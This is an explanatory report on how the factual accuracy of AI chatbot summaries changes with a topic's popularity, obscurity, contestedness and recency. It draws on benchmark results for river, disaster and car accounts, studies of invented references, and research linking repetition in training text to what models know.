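# Where AI summaries are reliable and where they fail: popular, niche and contested topics

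## What counts as a summary, and what makes a topic popular, niche or contested?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that generate text. People now ask these chatbots for short accounts they would once have looked up in an encyclopedia, typically with a request like "tell me about X". In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) built a test of factual accuracy around such requests, covering 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. The rivers include both the Yangtze, the longest in Asia, and the Pequonnock, a short river in Connecticut that reaches the sea at Bridgeport.

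A chatbot's answers about the Yangtze and the Pequonnock will look much alike. Both will give the river's length, source, course and some history in the same confident tone. The answer about the Yangtze deserves more trust because the model's training text repeats the basic facts about it, such as its length and its dams, many times. Few documents describe the Pequonnock, so a model can fill out its answer with details that are merely plausible for a small New England river.

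Suppose the request is instead for a summary of modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND, the physicist Mordehai Milgrom's 1983 proposal that gravity departs from Newton's law at very low accelerations. MOND would explain why the outer stars of galaxies orbit faster than the visible matter seems to allow. Most astronomers explain the same observations by unseen dark matter instead. Plenty has been written about MOND, but a summary can get the date, the equations and the names right and still mislead a reader about how strong the case is or how many specialists accept it.

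### How a model learns and how it answers

Developers start with pre-training, in which the model takes in a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training software compares that prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the right token more likely. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of a nursery rhyme, where the model must predict "had" from "Mary", then "a" from "Mary had", and so on. Models train on trillions of tokens, according to Jiang (2026) in *Introduction to Large Language Models*, a lecture for Argonne National Laboratory.

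OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that nobody labels the training text as true or false. Models learn facts because facts help them predict text. For example, a model is better at continuing "the capital of France is" if its parameters favour "Paris". Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows regular patterns, but they can't work out a pet's birthday that way because it follows no pattern. After pre-training, developers use a shorter stage of training to teach the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

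The model answers a question by running the same prediction with its parameters fixed. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks a likely one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. CSET gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic is named". The likely continuation, Kate Winslet, also answers the question of who played Rose.

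No step in this procedure looks up the fact. According to Jiang, the model has learned patterns of language, not a database of facts. A database with no entry for the Pequonnock's length returns a blank, but a language model always has a most likely next token. It produces an admission of ignorance only if training has made one likely at that point. Researchers call it a hallucination when the model instead produces a false or unsupported statement presented as fact.

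### Three tasks under one name

Strictly speaking, a summary condenses a text, but the word now covers three different jobs, including answering requests like "tell me about the Yangtze" that come with no text to condense. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests these jobs separately because a model that condenses documents well may do badly from memory, and vice versa. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), which tests only memory, makes the same distinctions.

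In a summary from memory, the model writes from its parameters, without a document or a search. It may invent a detail, attach a true detail to the wrong subject, or repeat outdated information. The reader gets no source to check, and any reference the model adds may also be invented.

For a summary of a supplied text, the user pastes in or uploads a document. One of Cheng and colleagues' test items supplies a study comparing pregnancies in women over 40 with pregnancies in women of 25 to 35. The model must report the outcomes for three kinds of complication, using only the document. Such summaries typically fail by adding something, such as a figure from the model's memory, or by omitting something, such as the condition on which a finding depended. A summary may also accurately reproduce a document that is wrong, and comparing the two will not reveal the error.

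A summary from search can fail in more places. The system turns the request into search queries, fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input. Jiang notes that the model's parameters don't change. The search may return pages on the wrong subject; English Wikipedia alone, for example, has articles on eight Colorado Rivers. It may return a poor page when a better one exists, or there may be no reliable page to return, which is called a data void. Even when the pages are good, the model can misreport them, or fill a gap from memory and still put a link beside the sentence. One chatbot may do all three jobs in one conversation, and having a search tool does not guarantee that it searched for a given answer.

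### Measuring popularity

To compare accuracy across subjects, researchers need to measure how well known each one is. The most direct measure would be the number of documents in the training data that mention the subject, but developers seldom publish that data, so most tests rely on stand-ins. The most common is page views, the number of times people opened the subject's Wikipedia article over some period. Another is incoming links, the number of other articles that link to it. A third is the number of statements that include the subject in Wikidata, a companion database to Wikipedia that stores facts in three parts, such as "Yangtze, flows into, East China Sea".

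These measures agree only in part. For rivers, Braslavski and colleagues found correlations above 0.7 between page views, incoming links and edits on English Wikipedia (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none). Agreement across languages can be much weaker. English and Chinese page views correlate at 0.62 for rivers but at only 0.16 for natural disasters, so a disaster that English readers often look up may get little attention from Chinese readers. Page views also reflect recent interest, while a model's training text has built up over decades. In the 2024 page views, Hurricane Beryl, which struck that year, ranks among the most popular disasters, while the 1977 Vrancea earthquake, which killed more than 1,500 people in Romania, ranks among the least popular.

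Attention is very unequal, whatever the measure. English Wikipedia's articles on 40,914 rivers drew 61.7 million views in 2024. The articles on 81 of those rivers got a third of the views, about 250,000 each, while the rest averaged about 1,000. Statisticians call such a distribution long-tailed because, on a graph of subjects from most to least popular, the line drops steeply and then stays low and nearly flat for a very long way.

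In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) divided the subjects in a class into three tiers by popularity, and Braslavski and colleagues used the same cutoffs. They ranked the subjects from most to least popular and kept a running total of their popularity. The subjects that make up the first third of the total are the head, those that make up the second third are the torso, and the rest are the tail. For films, which Sun and colleagues ranked by number of votes on IMDb, the head has 767 titles, the torso has 4,113 and the tail has more than 7.5 million.

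So "tail" refers to rank within a class, and something in the tail need not be obscure. The 5,000th most popular film in the world is in the tail, but critics have probably written plenty about it. A niche topic is one on which little has been written, whatever its rank or importance. The tests also leave out the most obscure subjects. Fewer than a tenth of the 426,449 rivers in Wikidata have an English Wikipedia article, and Braslavski and colleagues excluded the shortest articles, which contained too little to check an answer against.

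### Four properties that people run together

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, surveyed research on rare knowledge and found no agreed definition of it. They treat low frequency in the training text as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge to count as rare, and sort the cases by language, culture, specialism and time. A different division is more useful to someone reading a summary, because each of the following four properties can occur without the other three.

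The only difficulty in summarizing the Pequonnock River is that little has been written about it. The request is broad, the river has been there for thousands of years, and nobody disputes where it runs.

A narrow question can be hard even when its subject is famous. Oxford's Trinity College is very well documented, but Sun and colleagues ask which college is its sister (Churchill College, Cambridge), and few documents about Trinity mention that. Cheng and colleagues ask who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*, a popular American detective series of the 1970s. The answer is Tommy Morgan. You could not tell from the series' page views that the question was difficult.

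Sources disagree about MOND even though it is neither new nor narrow and has a large literature. Physicists have argued about it in print for more than forty years. A contested topic can also be niche, as when two small studies of a rare disorder reach opposite conclusions and nobody has run a third.

New subjects usually have little coverage, so it is hard to find a topic that is recent but not also obscure. The autumn of 2026 provided one. On November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The subject is famous, the question "has anyone proved it?" is simple, and the answer is not in dispute. But Anthropic's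 *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives that model a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of June 2026, the date up to which its knowledge is most complete and dependable, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same month for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. Answering from memory, either model would draw on more than 160 years of text in which the hypothesis is unproved, so abundant coverage makes the out-of-date answer more likely. Badhe and colleagues count events after the cutoff as part of the long tail, under the name "New Tail". Sun and colleagues instead removed recent films, books and papers from their test, so that newness would not be mistaken for obscurity.

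### Precision, recall, grounding and abstention

"Accurate" can mean several things when an answer is a paragraph or longer. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that most later tests of long answers have adapted. The researchers break an answer into atomic claims, which are short statements of a single piece of information, and check each one against a source they have chosen to trust.

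In a made-up example, a chatbot searches the web and writes ten claims about a river called the Ostrel, with a link to one page. A checker compares the claims with a trusted reference article and with the linked page.

| Claim in the answer | Reference article supports it | Linked page supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The Ostrel rises in the northern hills | Yes | Yes |
| It flows south | Yes | Yes |
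| It empties into the sea | Yes | Yes |
| It is 61 km long | No (16 km) | Yes (a misprint) |
| It passes through the town of Brell | Yes | Yes |
| It has two tributaries | Yes | No |
| A flood destroyed its only bridge in 1931 | No | No |
| It floods most springs | Yes | Yes |
| Trout live in its upper reaches | Yes | Yes |
| Its mouth is a nature reserve | Yes | No |

*Factual precision* is the share of the claims that the reference supports, here eight of ten, or 80%. *Factual recall* is the share of the facts belonging in the answer that it includes. If the reference holds 20 facts that a short account should include, and the eight correct claims cover eight of them, recall is 40%. *Grounding* is whether the linked page supports the claims, and here it supports seven of the ten. The wrong length is grounded but false because the page has a misprint. The claims about the tributaries and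 the nature reserve are true, but they are not on the linked page.

*Abstention* means the chatbot replies that it does not know. Recall is then zero and precision is undefined, because there are no claims to count. Min and colleagues average precision only over the requests that a model answers, and they warn that a model can raise its score by declining often or by saying less. Cutting the Ostrel answer to its first three claims, for example, raises precision to 100% but lowers recall to 15%. Other tests therefore report abstentions separately. Sun and colleagues tell the model to answer "unsure" when its confidence is low and count those replies separately from wrong ones.

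Precision also has limits. Every claim carries the same weight, so a wrong length lowers the score no more than a wrong remark about trout. Because the method checks claims one at a time, it can also miss errors in how they are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes up people who share a name. Each claim is true of one of them, so precision is 100% even though the person described does not exist. An answer about "the Colorado River" could likewise mix up rivers that share the name. The score also depends on the reference. Braslavski and colleagues found that in September 2025 Wikipedia gave the length of the Chicago River as 156 miles and Wikidata gave it as 1.6.

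For contested topics, the method's most important limitation is that it assumes the reference doesn't contradict itself and that whether it supports a claim is beyond debate. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, restates both assumptions. They hold well enough for biographies and rivers. Cheng and colleagues apply a similar standard in their memory test. Their annotators mark an answer as inaccurate if online sources dispute it, and the team drops the question unless a simple correction can fix it. A checker could use these methods to confirm that Milgrom published in 1983, but not to score whether the answer treated dark matter fairly.

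## How much less accurate are AI answers about obscure subjects?

Language models answering from memory do worse on obscure subjects than on famous ones in nearly every test researchers have run. In one large test from 2026, Wikipedia supported about three quarters of GPT-5's claims about the best-known rivers and half of its claims about little-known ones. Part of that difference may come from how the researchers checked the claims. In another 2026 test, a newer model, GPT-5.4, was almost as precise on obscure subjects as on popular ones but left out more about the obscure ones.

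The early results come from models that are now several years old. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) tested models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 short questions based on facts from Wikidata, and used page views to measure each subject's popularity. The best model they tried, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. The next year, Sun and colleagues put 18,000 questions to GPT-4, and its accuracy fell from 40% on the most popular subjects to 33% on the middle group and 19% on the least popular. Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT for biographies of 183 people, and its factual precision fell from 80% for the best known to 16% for the most obscure.

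### Rivers, disasters and cars

Braslavski and colleagues call their test set RiDiC, after rivers, disasters and cars. In each class they wanted 100 subjects from the head, 200 from the torso and 700 from the tail. Only 81 rivers and 20 natural disasters had enough page views to count as head, so they included all of those and took more from the tail. The head includes the Rio Grande and the Honda CR-V, the torso includes the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, and the tail includes the 2010 Salang avalanches in Afghanistan and the Moskvitch 402, a Soviet car.

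The researchers asked GPT-5 and two much smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, for an account of every subject. Another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, checked the English answers. It broke each answer into claims that each stated a single fact and made sense on their own. For each claim, software found the five most relevant paragraphs in the subject's Wikipedia article, and Llama 3.1 judged whether at least one of them supported it.

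The table gives the results for GPT-5. The last column is the average number of claims multiplied by the share that failed the check, which gives an estimate of the failed claims in a typical answer.

| Class and tier | Claims per answer | Factual precision | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, head | 30.0 | 74% | 7.8 |
| Rivers, torso | 29.2 | 63% | 10.8 |
| Rivers, tail | 27.2 | 50% | 13.6 |
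| Disasters, head | 25.2 | 88% | 3.0 |
| Disasters, torso | 27.5 | 85% | 4.1 |
| Disasters, tail | 25.1 | 63% | 9.3 |
| Cars, head | 27.0 | 77% | 6.2 |
| Cars, torso | 28.6 | 72% | 8.0 |
| Cars, tail | 26.7 | 63% | 9.9 |

GPT-5 wrote almost as much about obscure subjects as about famous ones, so readers can't tell from an answer's length how well supported it is. An answer about an obscure river has 27 claims, of which about 14 lack support, while an answer about a famous river has 30, of which 8 lack support. For disasters, the number of unsupported claims triples, from 3 for famous ones to 9 for obscure ones.

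The decline also varies by subject. GPT-5's precision on rivers falls by a similar amount at each step, while its precision on disasters hardly changes between head and torso, then drops by 22 percentage points between torso and tail. This may be because an earthquake can be well outside the top 20 and still have plenty written about it.

The smaller models did much worse. Llama 3's precision was 58% for well-known rivers and 25% for obscure ones, so about 22 of the 30 claims in a typical answer about an obscure river lacked support. Qwen's scores were similar. GPT-5's figures therefore may not apply to a small model used on a phone or laptop.

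Questions about river length show how far off an answer is, as well as whether it is wrong. Braslavski and colleagues used software to find the lengths in the answers and compared them with Wikidata. GPT-5's root mean square error, an average that gives extra weight to large errors, was 51 km on head rivers, 67 km on torso rivers and 99 km on tail rivers. Popular rivers are generally longer, so an error of the same size is usually a larger share of an obscure river's length. Between head and tail, the average percentage error of the two small models rose from 7% to 63% for Llama 3 and from 3% to 80% for Qwen. GPT-5's was 10% for the head, 4% for the torso and 17% for the tail. Its head figure may be worse than its torso figure because a few short rivers can have a large effect on an average of percentages.

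GPT-5 also seems to have left out some rivers' lengths. The researchers could compare its figure with Wikidata's for 76 of the 81 head rivers but only 420 of the 719 tail rivers. They could compare 507 tail rivers for Qwen, so Wikidata must have had a length for at least that many. For at least 87 of those rivers, GPT-5 either gave no length or gave it in a form the software missed.

The pattern also appears in Chinese and Bengali. GPT-5's precision in Chinese was 50% on head rivers and 35% on tail rivers, though the automatic checker is less dependable in that language. When the researchers tested the checker on older human-labelled claims translated into Chinese, its average score was 7.8 percentage points below the human one. In *From Facts to Folklore*, Chowdhury, Haque and colleagues (2025) tested six models in Bengali on short questions about 5,265 Wikipedia terms and found that accuracy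 rose with page views.

### How much of the gap comes from the checking?

Braslavski and colleagues also checked the same answers against each subject's own article plus the top ten pages that Wikipedia's search returned for its title. Adding these pages roughly halved GPT-5's gap between popular and obscure subjects.

| Class | Head: article only | Head: with search results | Tail: article only | Tail: with search results | Change in gap (points) |
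|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74% | 66% | 50% | 53% | 24 to 13 |
| Disasters | 88% | 76% | 63% | 62% | 25 to 14 |
| Cars | 77% | 67% | 63% | 59% | 14 to 8 |

The extra pages halved the gap, mostly because head scores fell by 8 to 12 points. If short Wikipedia articles had caused half of the original gap, tail scores should have risen with the extra pages. They rose by three points for rivers but fell slightly for disasters and cars.

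Those scores probably fell because the checker still received only five paragraphs for each claim, so paragraphs from the search results sometimes displaced better ones from the main article. The answers hadn't changed, and adding pages doesn't remove the support for a claim. Braslavski and colleagues conclude that the main articles on popular subjects already gave enough context. The 13-point gap for rivers is therefore no more trustworthy than the 24-point one. The extra pages lowered scores more in Chinese, where GPT-5's score on tail rivers fell from 35% to 15%.

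Short articles do cause some scoring errors, though, which make answers about obscure subjects look less accurate than they are. GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard brought heavy rain and localized flooding to coastal Texas and Louisiana. The checker found no support for either claim in the storm's own article, but it did find support in the search results. Similarly, if a small river's article has a few paragraphs on its course and nothing on its fish, the checker would find no support there for a true claim about its trout, whereas it could check a similar claim about the Yangtze against a long article.

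Searching Wikipedia only partly solves the problem, because it may have little else on the subject. A search can also bring up a different subject with the same name, whose page might appear to support a false claim. The researchers counted 3,293 non-unique names among the rivers.

The choice of subjects has the opposite effect. The test excludes more than half of the rivers with an English Wikipedia article, because their articles are either stubs, which editors have marked as too short or incomplete, or under 200 characters long. GPT-5 may well do worse on those rivers than on the ones in the test.

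Then there is the checker itself, a model far smaller than GPT-5. Suppose it wrongly rejects a share *a* of the claims that the evidence supports and wrongly accepts a share *b* of those it doesn't. If the true precision is *p*, the measured precision is

*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*.

If the checker's error rates are the same for famous and obscure subjects, the gap will look too small, because the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (1 − *a* − *b*). With both rates at 10%, for example, a true gap of 30 points would show up as 24. But the rates may differ. Llama 3.1 learned about the Yangtze in training, so it might accept a true claim about the river that none of the five paragraphs mentions. That would make the gap look too large.

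An unsupported claim is also not necessarily false. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked claims from them with three possible verdicts instead of two. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims by GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, and contradicted only 1.2%. The other 30.5% were unverifiable. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), which describes a website for browsing the articles, calls this failure "silence, not error". That description is generous, because the model did make the claims. An unverifiable claim may be a true detail missing from the checkers' sources, or an invention that nobody has had a reason to correct. The share of false claims could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

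The same uncertainty applies to the 14 unsupported claims in a typical answer about a tail river. A reader probably couldn't confirm these claims from the river's Wikipedia article, and an unknown number are false. The comparison of river lengths is better evidence that the answers themselves get worse, because it didn't use the small checker or the text of the articles. GPT-5's typical error in kilometres was nearly twice as large for tail rivers as for head rivers, even though tail rivers are generally shorter.

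### Errors or omissions?

RiDiC measures only precision, so it can't show how much the answers left out. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) also measured factual recall. The researchers prompted models to list all the facts they could about a subject as short statements. For each subject, they built a reference averaging about 110 facts from its Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents. Another model, Gemma 4 26B, then checked whether the reference supported the listed facts and whether the list covered the facts in the reference.

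The popularity test used 200 subjects from each of three bands, based on the number of statements about each subject in Wikidata. Subjects in the least popular band had fewer than 20 statements, and those in the most popular had 50 or more.

| Model and measure | Least popular | Middle | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, precision | 76% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4, recall | 24% | 29% | 39% |
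| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 51% | 51% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, recall | 26% | 28% | 36% |

GPT-5.4's precision hardly changed with a subject's popularity, but its recall was more than 1.5 times as high on the most popular subjects as on the least popular. DeepSeek V3.2 got worse on both measures as subjects became more obscure. Llama 4 Scout, the third model tested, had such low recall on all subjects (6% to 8%) that popularity made almost no difference.

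Obscurity can increase a model's omissions more than its errors. As a made-up example, suppose a reference lists 40 facts about each of two rivers. A model makes 20 claims about the famous river and gets 16 right, so its precision is 80% (16 of 20) and its recall is 40% (16 of 40). It has learned less about the obscure river, so it makes only 12 claims and gets 9 right. Precision falls to 75% and recall to 22.5%. If the model had guessed at 8 more claims and got 3 right, recall would have been 30% but precision only 60%. The model has learned the same amount about the obscure river with or without the guesses, so the difference in scores comes only from guessing.

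Giordano and Razniewski encouraged the models to write less about obscure subjects. They told the models that a very popular subject might need 50 to 100 facts and a less popular one only 5 or 10, and to return an empty list if they didn't know the subject. People who type "tell me about the Pequonnock River" rarely add such instructions. RiDiC's open-ended requests are closer to ordinary use, and in response to them GPT-5 made nearly as many claims about obscure subjects as about popular ones.

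Giordano and Razniewski also varied the number of facts they suggested, using a general sample of subjects. When they suggested the fewest, 5 to 10 for a popular subject and one for an obscure subject, GPT-5.4's precision was 78% and its recall was 21%. When they suggested the most, 100 to 200 for a popular subject and 10 to 20 for an obscure one, its precision was 72% and its recall was 27%. DeepSeek's average list grew from 11 facts to 56, while its recall rose from 20% to 27% and its precision fell from 69% to 49%. Asking for more detail adds some true facts, but with some models most of the additions will be unsupported. Min and colleagues had similarly found that claims near the end of biographies were less precise than those near the beginning.

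Besides the instructions, three differences would tend to make precision look steadier in *Beyond Questions* than in RiDiC. The top band in *Beyond Questions* is the most popular 5% of subjects, whereas RiDiC's head is the most popular 0.2% of rivers, so the contrast in popularity is milder. Giordano and Razniewski also required articles of at least 2,000 characters, ten times RiDiC's minimum. They used web documents as well as Wikipedia, so a true claim about an obscure subject had a better chance of being supported.

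Their checker did well at separating true facts from altered ones. It accepted 91.5% of facts taken from the Wikipedia articles, but only 2.2% after the researchers replaced part of each fact with the matching part of a fact about something else. It was less dependable on recall, where it agreed with people on 75 of 100 cases. In one case, it marked the fact that Portugal's Ramal de Braga is a branch line as missing because the model had called it a railway line. The recall figures also depend on how much information the reference contains. In a trial with 100 subjects, 20 web documents held about 41% of the information in 200 documents. So GPT-5.4 did not necessarily omit 76% of what is known about obscure subjects, and the difference between the bands is more informative than any one percentage.

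Errors and omissions have followed different patterns since at least GPT-4. In Sun and colleagues' test, GPT-4's share of wrong answers fell from 23% on popular subjects to 16% on obscure ones, because it more often replied that it was unsure. Llama 2's share rose from 30% to 39%. GPT-4 had not learned more about obscure subjects than about popular ones, so an error rate alone can be misleading.

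A model may also omit a fact that it has in some sense learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts in its test, but often failed to produce them when asked, especially the obscure ones. Someone who reads a short, correct account of a rare disorder cannot tell that its most serious complication is missing, whether the model never learned it or failed to produce it.

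### Invented references

It is easier to establish that a reference is invented, rather than just impossible to confirm, because a thorough search will usually show whether a paper exists. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) compared invented references across three mental disorders. Major depressive disorder is well known and heavily studied, binge eating disorder is less so, and body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, is the least known and studied of the three.

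In June 2025 the researchers asked GPT-4o to write two literature reviews on each disorder, one a general overview and the other about treatments delivered by app or website. They requested about 2,000 words and at least 20 references for each review. GPT-4o did not search for papers, so it had to produce the references from memory. The researchers looked for all 176 references in several databases and, where necessary, in the journals themselves. They found that GPT-4o had invented 35 of them, or 20%.

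| Disorder | Invented, general review | Invented, specialised review | Invented, both reviews | Real references with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| Binge eating | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) | 26 of 43 (60%) |
| Body dysmorphic | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

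Many of the real references had a wrong year, volume or page number. Taken together, the last two columns show that 60% of the references for depression were real and free of errors, compared with 43% for binge eating disorder and 21% for body dysmorphic disorder. A working link did not prove that a paper existed. GPT-4o gave 33 of the invented papers a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated papers.

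The comparison with depression fits the idea that models invent more where less has been written, but the other results don't consistently fit it. The specialised review of body dysmorphic disorder had the narrowest topic of the six, yet GPT-4o invented a smaller share of references there than in the general review of the same disorder, and a far smaller share than in the specialised review of binge eating disorder. Of the real references, 7 of 13 were free of errors, compared with 3 of 21 in the general review.

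Six reviews are too few to explain such differences. Linardon and colleagues' statistical test gave a probability of about one in a thousand that differences this large between the disorders would arise by chance, but it treated the 176 references as independent. GPT-4o wrote each review in a single run, with the earlier references in its input as it generated later ones, so one invention could make others more likely. A single review contributed 11 of the 17 inventions for binge eating disorder, and without it the rate would be 17% instead of 28%. The researchers ran each prompt only once and note that another run might have given different rates. The study is good evidence that GPT-4o could invent many references on less familiar disorders, but weak evidence of how many it would invent on another disorder.

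### Larger tests and newer models

Chatbots were already known to invent references. Linardon and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Walters and Wilder requested short reviews on 42 topics and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. For medical reviews, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites rates from 28.6% for GPT-4 to 91.4% for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

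Newer models do not always invent fewer references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references in four fields from ten models working without search. GPT-5 mini had the lowest rate of invented references, at 11.4%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest, at 56.8%, compared with 48.8% for its predecessor, Haiku 3.5. Most of the ten are small or inexpensive models, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest models available in late 2026. The rates are also somewhat too high, because Naser counted a reference as invented if three databases held no close match, and a web search for 75 of these found that eight were real.

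Popularity affected the references in Naser's test too. Every model invented a larger share of its references when asked for recent work than when asked for foundational work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. The real papers that the models named tended to be famous, with a median of 359 to 1,133 citations, depending on the model. *GhostCite* (2026) likewise found that the real papers that came up repeatedly were well known, such as the one that introduced U-Net, a widely used method of image analysis.

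Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating Linardon and colleagues' study on a larger scale. In *Predictable Confabulations*, they asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics came in six groups of four, running from broad to narrow, with scholarly literature ranging from millions of works to fewer than 50. An automatic system scored each reference from 0 to 1 by comparing its title, authors, year, publication and identifier with real records.

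For 16 of the models, with known sizes from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted a single formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic. σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the other Greek letters are constants estimated from the data. Because of the logarithms, each tenfold increase in *P* or *S* counts as one step. Together, *P* and *S* explained 60% of the variation in quality.

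In a simpler linear version of the formula, topics with ten times as much literature scored about 0.08 higher, which adds up to about 0.4 over the whole range of topics. Within the Llama family, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.22 higher, so it could do roughly as well as the smaller model even if its topic had several hundred times less literature. That fits the large difference between GPT-5 and the two small models in RiDiC. But the topics with less literature were also narrower, so the study can't fully separate the effect of having fewer papers from the effect of a more specific request being harder.

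In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 real papers and asked who wrote them. Their main error rate is the share of all the different names in the true and generated lists that appear in only one list. If a paper has four authors and the model gives four names, three of them correct, there are five different names and two appear in only one list, so the error rate is 40%. The rate was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones, and the same trend appeared in all eight disciplines they tested.

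Most of the scientific literature is obscure by citation count. In the set of 1.92 million papers from which Zhong and colleagues drew their sample, the median paper had seven citations, and 37% had two or fewer. The researchers told the models to return only a list of names, which made it hard to leave anything out. On average, the share of returned names that were wrong differed from the share of true authors who were missing by less than one percentage point, so the models were mostly replacing missing authors with other people's names.

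Requesting a long list of references can have a similar effect. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a 2026 cardiology study, found no invented references when the researchers requested up to ten. When they requested more, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, or 17%. Nine were on a broad, emerging topic for which the researchers wanted 22 articles, and none were on the established topics. All ten came after the eleventh place in a list. Because the study tested search tools, the good results on short lists may not carry over to answers from memory.

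Popularity does not predict every kind of error. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested whether models could give the right code for a medical concept in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical terms. How often the models invented a code for a concept had almost no correlation (−0.04) with how common the concept was in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. One possible reason is that the codes are arbitrary numbers, which doctors may leave out even when they write about a condition every day. A model could therefore know a condition well but have seldom seen its code.

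## Why do models know well-covered subjects better?

Repetition is the best-established reason. A model is more likely to answer a question correctly if the answer appears many times in its training text, and in a retraining experiment, removing the relevant documents lowered accuracy. Other explanations have narrower or weaker support. A model has limited space for facts, and training tends to fill that space with common ones. A theorem links a model's errors to the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. Well-known subjects also have many independent accounts, so the others may outweigh a mistake in one, though this is mostly an inference.

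### Repetition

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took two large sets of factual questions and counted the training documents from which a model might have learned each answer. They used models whose training text was public. Software identified the people, places and things in 2.1 terabytes of text and matched each to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" counted as the same person. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the researchers counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

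A document can mention both Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. The researchers read one of the counted documents for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% had some relevant information. The counts therefore overstate how often the fact itself appeared in the training data. They still predict accuracy better than a count of every document about the subject. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about the subject alone did not predict accuracy. That fits the earlier example of Trinity College, Oxford, which is famous although few documents name its sister college.

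The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The rise is roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase in documents adds about ten percentage points.

In tests by Kandpal and colleagues, models had trouble with questions about rare facts because they were answering from memory, not because the questions were harder. Five people had each answered the same questions with a Wikipedia article in front of them. The researchers compared one person's answer with the other four and found that people agreed most on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which shows that the rare questions were no more confusing than the common ones. The comparison doesn't measure human memory, since these people were reading. The researchers also gave GPT-Neo models the right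 paragraph for each question, and those models then did better on the rare questions too.

To test whether having more relevant documents causes higher accuracy, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then picked 100 questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted every relevant document, which removed about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, so deleting those documents could not lower accuracy much.

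The second model was also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall, and the deleted documents contained other information about the same subjects. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the result. The experiment shows that the relevant documents matter, but because it removed all of them at once, it doesn't show that each tenfold increase in their number adds ten points.

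Later researchers counted exposures more accurately by adding made-up facts to training text a known number of times. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes models of 360 million parameters trained this way. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures to a fact and levelled off at around 1,000. Document counts in natural text suggest slower learning, possibly because many of the counted documents mention the subject without stating the fact.

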